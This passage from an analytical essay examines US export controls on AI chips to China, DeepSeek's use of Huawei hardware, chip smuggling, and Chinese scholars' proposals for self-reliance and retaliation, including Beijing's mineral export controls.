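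A nine-month lag is still shorter than the compute gap would suggest. McGuire reports that the compute needed for the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a lab with only a sixth as much compute would be about 15 months behind if only compute mattered. This calculation is crude, since no lab uses a whole country's compute to train one model, but it suggests that Chinese labs are making up part of the difference in other ways.

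One way is to follow other labs, which takes fewer resources than leading. A lab can copy methods that others have already shown to work, or train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Chinese labs have also become good at saving compute, as Zhao's source in 2023 thought they might. And a company can concentrate its chips on one strong model while running fewer experiments and serving fewer users. A comparison of the best models won't show those cutbacks. DeepSeek, one of China's leading labs, has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, according to McGuire.

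DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Running a finished model is less demanding than training one. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It also plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to AInauten's *DeepSeek Plans Big Huawei AI Chip Order to Power New Data Center*. That would be more chips than Horinger has. These reports don't show that DeepSeek has trained a leading model without Nvidia, but it has made considerable progress with Huawei's chips since the failed run.

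These orders are the best support for Zhao's suggestion that the controls could backfire. An essay in American Affairs argues that without the controls, Chinese chip factories would have remained reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's, could also improve faster now that the controls are pushing Chinese labs to use it and find its faults. For now, the domestic industry can't meet demand. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it did not have enough for China.

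Clague goes further than Zhao and argues that the controls have missed their original goals and in many ways backfired. He says they deprived American companies of revenue and exposure to competition, made China more secretive, and gave up the leverage that Chinese dependence on American technology would have given the United States. His evidence of Chinese progress is weaker than his list of harms. He cites LogicFolding, a circuit-stacking technique that Huawei announced in May 2026 as a way to make advanced chips without EUV machines, but Epoch AI does not expect an AI chip that uses it before 2030. He also quotes the Nvidia chief executive's remark that China was only "nanoseconds" behind, but the chief executive wanted permission to sell there. Clague admits that Chinese secrecy makes the policy's results hard to judge.

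### Leaks

Another difficulty is that much of the hardware behind China's progress came from abroad. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. Chinese companies also stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls, according to Epoch AI. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, revealed a TSMC die and South Korean memory. Horinger, a showpiece of Chinese computing, runs almost entirely on 910Cs, so it probably contains many foreign-made parts.

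The stockpile should run out in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips that year. Half would use a slower kind of memory that China can produce in quantity, and only about 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Most of the rest would depend on old stock and smuggling. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

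Foreign chips helped to train and run Chinese models, which complicates the claim that those models prove the controls have failed. Huawei's low output does not settle that the controls work either, since Chinese companies got hold of so much else. Export controls always leak to some extent, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the rapid growth in demand for AI makes these difficult to enforce. The record so far is a much better guide to the effects of leaky controls than to those of strict ones.

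In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict China's remote access to advanced compute (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). Until then, Chinese developers could rent American chips in data centres abroad. Zhao had mentioned limits on cloud services more than three years earlier, in 2023. Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States enforced such a rule, stopped the smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, its compute advantage over China in 2027 would double, from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030 the advantage could be between 5:1 and 17:1, depending mainly on how many chips China can make for itself.

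## How Zhao thinks China should respond

Zhao's advice on chips takes up two long sentences at the end of his 2023 article. He writes that China should prepare for the worst and build its own chip industry while staying open to foreign technology and partners. He calls this a "two-wheel drive" of autonomy and openness (自主与开放双轮驱动). He does not explain what China should do when the two conflict. He also does not mention retaliation, which Beijing has since used often.

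### The advice in the 2023 article

In the first of the two sentences, which is about defence, Zhao wants China to practise "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a favourite phrase of Xi Jinping's for planning around the worst case, by anticipating new American measures and guarding against them in time. He also wants China to find its own path to self-reliance in chips to support its economic, technological and military security. By mentioning military security, he partly concedes the American case, since US officials justify the controls by citing how chips benefit China's armed forces.

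Zhao recommends that China use its large market and many technical workers to keep up scientific exchange and take part in global chip innovation. He says China should also try to undo the American "chip alliance" and steer other countries towards a balance between development and security.

Most of what Zhao recommends corresponds to a weakness he sees in US policy, although he does not draw the links himself. Self-reliance makes sense if the controls can slow China but not stop it. China's market gives American chip companies a reason to lobby against controls that cost them sales. Openness towards Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies takes advantage of their governments' resentment of American pressure. China's supply of engineers is an advantage over the United States, which Zhao says is short of skilled chip workers.

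Zhao doesn't say what self-reliance would cost, how long it should take or which foreign products China should replace first. His figure for Chinese spending since 2014, 150 billion dollars, comes from a letter two American cabinet secretaries sent to Congress. He also proposes no specific retaliation, although Beijing had announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, on 3 July 2023, early enough for him to discuss them. He appears to have published nothing since then about China's mineral controls or about whether Chinese companies should buy American AI chips.

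His February 2024 essay adds little beyond a warning that China "needs to prepare for greater pressure" and must do its best to keep its own development sustainable. The call to prepare was also a forecast, which proved correct when the United States imposed new controls in December 2024.

### Where self-reliance and openness conflict

ASML had reason to complain about export controls because they threatened its sales in China. If Chinese factories replaced its machines with domestic ones, ASML would lose less from a ban and have less reason to resist Washington. Successful self-reliance would therefore weaken the opposition from foreign companies that Zhao hopes will loosen the alliance.

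Openness can also hold back self-reliance. In *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, Peking University professor Lu Feng writes that AMEC made China's first chip-etching machines, but mainland factories would not buy them, so it had to sell to Taiwanese companies first. Chinese chip designers likewise ordered from TSMC because they thought SMIC was not advanced enough. Each company made a reasonable choice, but domestic suppliers lost the customers they needed to improve. Lu says this changed only after American sanctions forced Chinese companies to buy from one another.

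One Chinese argument is that the conflict is smaller than it looks. In *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S.* (2025), He Pengyu argues that a stronger domestic industry draws foreign companies in, because they fear losing the market to Chinese competitors. His example is STMicroelectronics, a European company that agreed to make 40-nanometre chips in China with the manufacturer Hua Hong. STMicroelectronics' chief executive said that Chinese companies would otherwise dominate their home market and use it as a platform to compete abroad.

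This is a decent reply for mature chips. But STMicroelectronics was protecting its sales in China, which a company can do without lobbying its government against export controls. The example is also weak evidence about advanced equipment, which foreign suppliers may not be allowed to sell even if they want to. The conflict is probably mildest in the near term, while Chinese machines are still worse and foreign suppliers have a lot of business to protect. Zhao could have recommended a sequence based on this, but he doesn't.

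### Talent and "bounded openness"

Zhao gave more detailed advice in *大国竞争下美国科技人才政策的重塑及其影响* (2026), an article on US policy towards scientists and engineers that he wrote with Chen Yutong, a master's student at Fudan. Zhao and Chen argue that Washington is shutting out foreign talent while trying to train more Americans. They treat the October 2022 rules as part of this because they cover people as well as goods. This time Zhao correctly describes the provision on people as a restriction on unlicensed support. He and Chen also briefly mention the October 2023 update and report the Commerce Department's stated aim of closing loopholes.

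Zhao and Chen forecast that technology relations between the two countries will show "bounded openness" (有边界的开放). They expect cooperation to continue in fewer fields, mainly on shared problems such as climate change, pandemics and AI governance, and governments to demand more compliance and transparency from participants. This would extend a trend already visible in student exchanges. They report that the number of Chinese students in the United States fell from 372,500 in 2019–20 to 265,900 in 2024–25. Fewer than 2,000 Americans a year now study in China, down from 11,000 in 2019.

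They recommend that China train more scientists and engineers for its key industries and expand international cooperation on basic research, frontier fields and global problems. It should also attract foreign talent with research funding, help commercialising discoveries, and stable, predictable rules. One reason they give is that Washington is driving people away, for example with a 100,000-dollar fee for the H-1B visa that many foreign engineers use.

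The article leaves it unclear how many people China could attract. Zhao and Chen first write that more than 70% of foreign students who earn doctorates in the United States stay to work there, but later write that 76% of those with doctorates in science and engineering leave. These figures are very hard to reconcile and imply very different numbers of potential recruits.

### What other Chinese scholars propose

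Zhao's general approach is common in China. *美国关键和新兴技术出口管制政策走向研判与对策研究* (Han and Xiong, 2024), a study of American think-tank proposals on export controls, also recommends more domestic innovation, early warning of new controls and international cooperation.

Wei Zongyou's *China Daily* article *The chips are down* (2023) mainly criticises Washington. Like Zhao, Wei treats Jake Sullivan's September 2022 speech as a turning point. He argues that the controls will not stop China's technological development but will badly damage the chip industries of the United States and its allies. The article offers no advice for Beijing, which is unsurprising in a commentary for foreign readers.

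Lu is much more confrontational than Zhao. He says America's "nuclear weapon" is technology and China's is its market. If a foreign company enforces American sanctions, he wants Beijing to scrutinise and restrict its sales in China. For example, if ASML withholds its best machines, China could block sales of the company's ordinary ones, which would also create customers for Chinese manufacturers. Lu presents this as "cooperation in the midst of struggle" and says that decoupling is good for nobody.

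Lu is also far more specific about self-reliance. He wants a body that reports directly to the Communist Party's central leadership to coordinate the effort, modelled on the one that ran China's nuclear weapons programme. The effort would aim first for a 28-nanometre chip production line without American equipment, then for one without any foreign equipment, and later for 14-nanometre chips. Companies would still have to make products that customers want at a competitive price.

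Lu's estimate of China's leverage is weak. He says Nvidia and Qualcomm earn more than 70% of their revenue in China, but for Nvidia this is far above the share its finance chief gave. His industry-wide figures are more plausible. In these, China accounted for $192.5 billion of the $555.9 billion in world chip sales in 2021, or 34.6%, which is less than half the 75% Zhao claims for Chinese demand. Lu's plan also conflicts with itself, because the first production line would depend on European, Japanese and South Korean equipment, and blocking ASML's ordinary machines would make that line harder to build.

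He Pengyu, a former student of Lu's, thinks China's response should centre on mature chips. His model is Japan, whose companies learned to make reliable, cheap, low-power chips for calculators and then used those skills to overtake American memory makers in the 1980s. Chinese companies could learn in the same way from making chips for cars and appliances. He Pengyu notes that their expansion has already helped domestic toolmakers, with revenue at Naura, the largest, growing by about 50% a year since 2020.

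Lu also suggests withholding mature chips in response to American restrictions on advanced ones, and He Pengyu says China could use its mature chips to impose a "chokehold" of its own. Withholding these chips might well hurt foreign carmakers, but many of them are in countries that Zhao wants to win over. It would also give those carmakers a reason to find other suppliers, just as American controls have done for China.

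### What Beijing did

State investment, the policy closest to Zhao's advice, began long before he gave it. China set up its main chip investment fund in 2014. By September 2023 the fund was trying to raise a third round, mainly for chipmaking equipment. DW reported that the organisers were struggling to get money from local governments and state companies, and that investigations of more than ten executives connected with the fund had slowed its work. The third round launched in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about 47 billion dollars. Zhao's call for self-reliance does not address the fundraising problems or the investigations.

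China's mineral export controls go well beyond what Zhao recommended. Wachtmeister (2025) concludes in *China's mineral export restrictions* that the 2023 and 2024 controls on gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony were mainly a response to American restrictions on chips and advanced computing. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) describes China and the United States as hampering each other from opposite ends of the supply chain.

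China, which refines about 85% of the world's rare earths, began to require export licences for several of them in April 2025, during the tariff dispute with Trump. Manufacturers use one of these, yttrium, to coat jet engine turbines. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, calculated that Chinese yttrium shipments to the United States fell from 333 tons in the eight months before April 2025 to 17 tons afterwards (FDD, 2026).

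On 9 October 2025 Beijing announced that it would also control some goods made abroad. Foreign companies would need its approval to export products in which Chinese materials made up as little as 0.1% of the value (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). This copied the American claim of authority over foreign-made goods. Beijing also blacklisted TechInsights, the research firm that had identified SMIC's 7-nanometre chip. Many in Washington saw the October measures as a disproportionate escalation. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, considered them a reciprocal answer to the large expansion of American controls on 29 September (Geopolitechs, *Chinese Top Trade Expert*).

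These measures worked against Zhao's aim of loosening the alliance. Fortune (2025) reported that European and Japanese officials joined the United States in denouncing them and that the G7 promised a united front. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, ASML, whose chief executive Zhao quotes as a critic of export controls, was preparing for disruption from China's own controls. The measures also have a longer-term drawback, according to The Diplomat (2025), because governments are speeding up their search for other suppliers.

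But retaliation seems to have got results. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (UI, 2025) thinks China's measures may have helped push Washington into talks in May 2025, though they also delayed supplies to other countries. ITIF's *How China Used Rare Earths and the US Playbook* (2025) links the minerals to the easing of American chip restrictions that summer. When Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, that autumn, China suspended only the October rules, which had not yet taken full effect, and kept the earlier licensing. Pressure on minerals probably did more to soften American chip policy in 2025 than China's openness to foreign partners did.

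Beijing's treatment of Nvidia fits Zhao's call for self-reliance but not his hope of using the market to keep foreign partners. In July 2025, soon after Washington promised to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that the chip contained a back door, but Chinese officials then discouraged purchases of it. Beijing's actions resemble Lu's proposal to control access to the market, except that Nvidia had been lobbying to sell more to China and Beijing's stated concern was security.

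Beijing also wavered over the H200. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that the chip was not allowed in, and later that month Beijing reportedly approved a first batch for several large technology companies. Zhao's advice could support either decision, since buying the chips helps AI developers and refusing them helps Chinese chipmakers. In October a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought some H200s, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). The purchase shows that the chips were available in China, but it is poor evidence of how many Beijing was willing to let in.

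The case for preparing for worse became stronger in November 2026, when a new American rule narrowed Chinese AI chip designers' access to foreign factories. Gu (2026) reported in *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道*, an article for the business magazine Caixin, that several of these designers had still been relying on Samsung's and TSMC's supply chains. Gu expected the rule to hurt AI developers but thought it might help China's own chipmakers and equipment companies.

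China is also limiting what it shares. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to the country's export control list, according to TMTPost's *“Manus效应”的辐射* (2026). The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. Zhao and Chen had advised China to expand cooperation in frontier fields, and they blamed the shrinking of scientific exchange mainly on Washington. If the draft takes effect, China itself will set some of the limits in "bounded openness".
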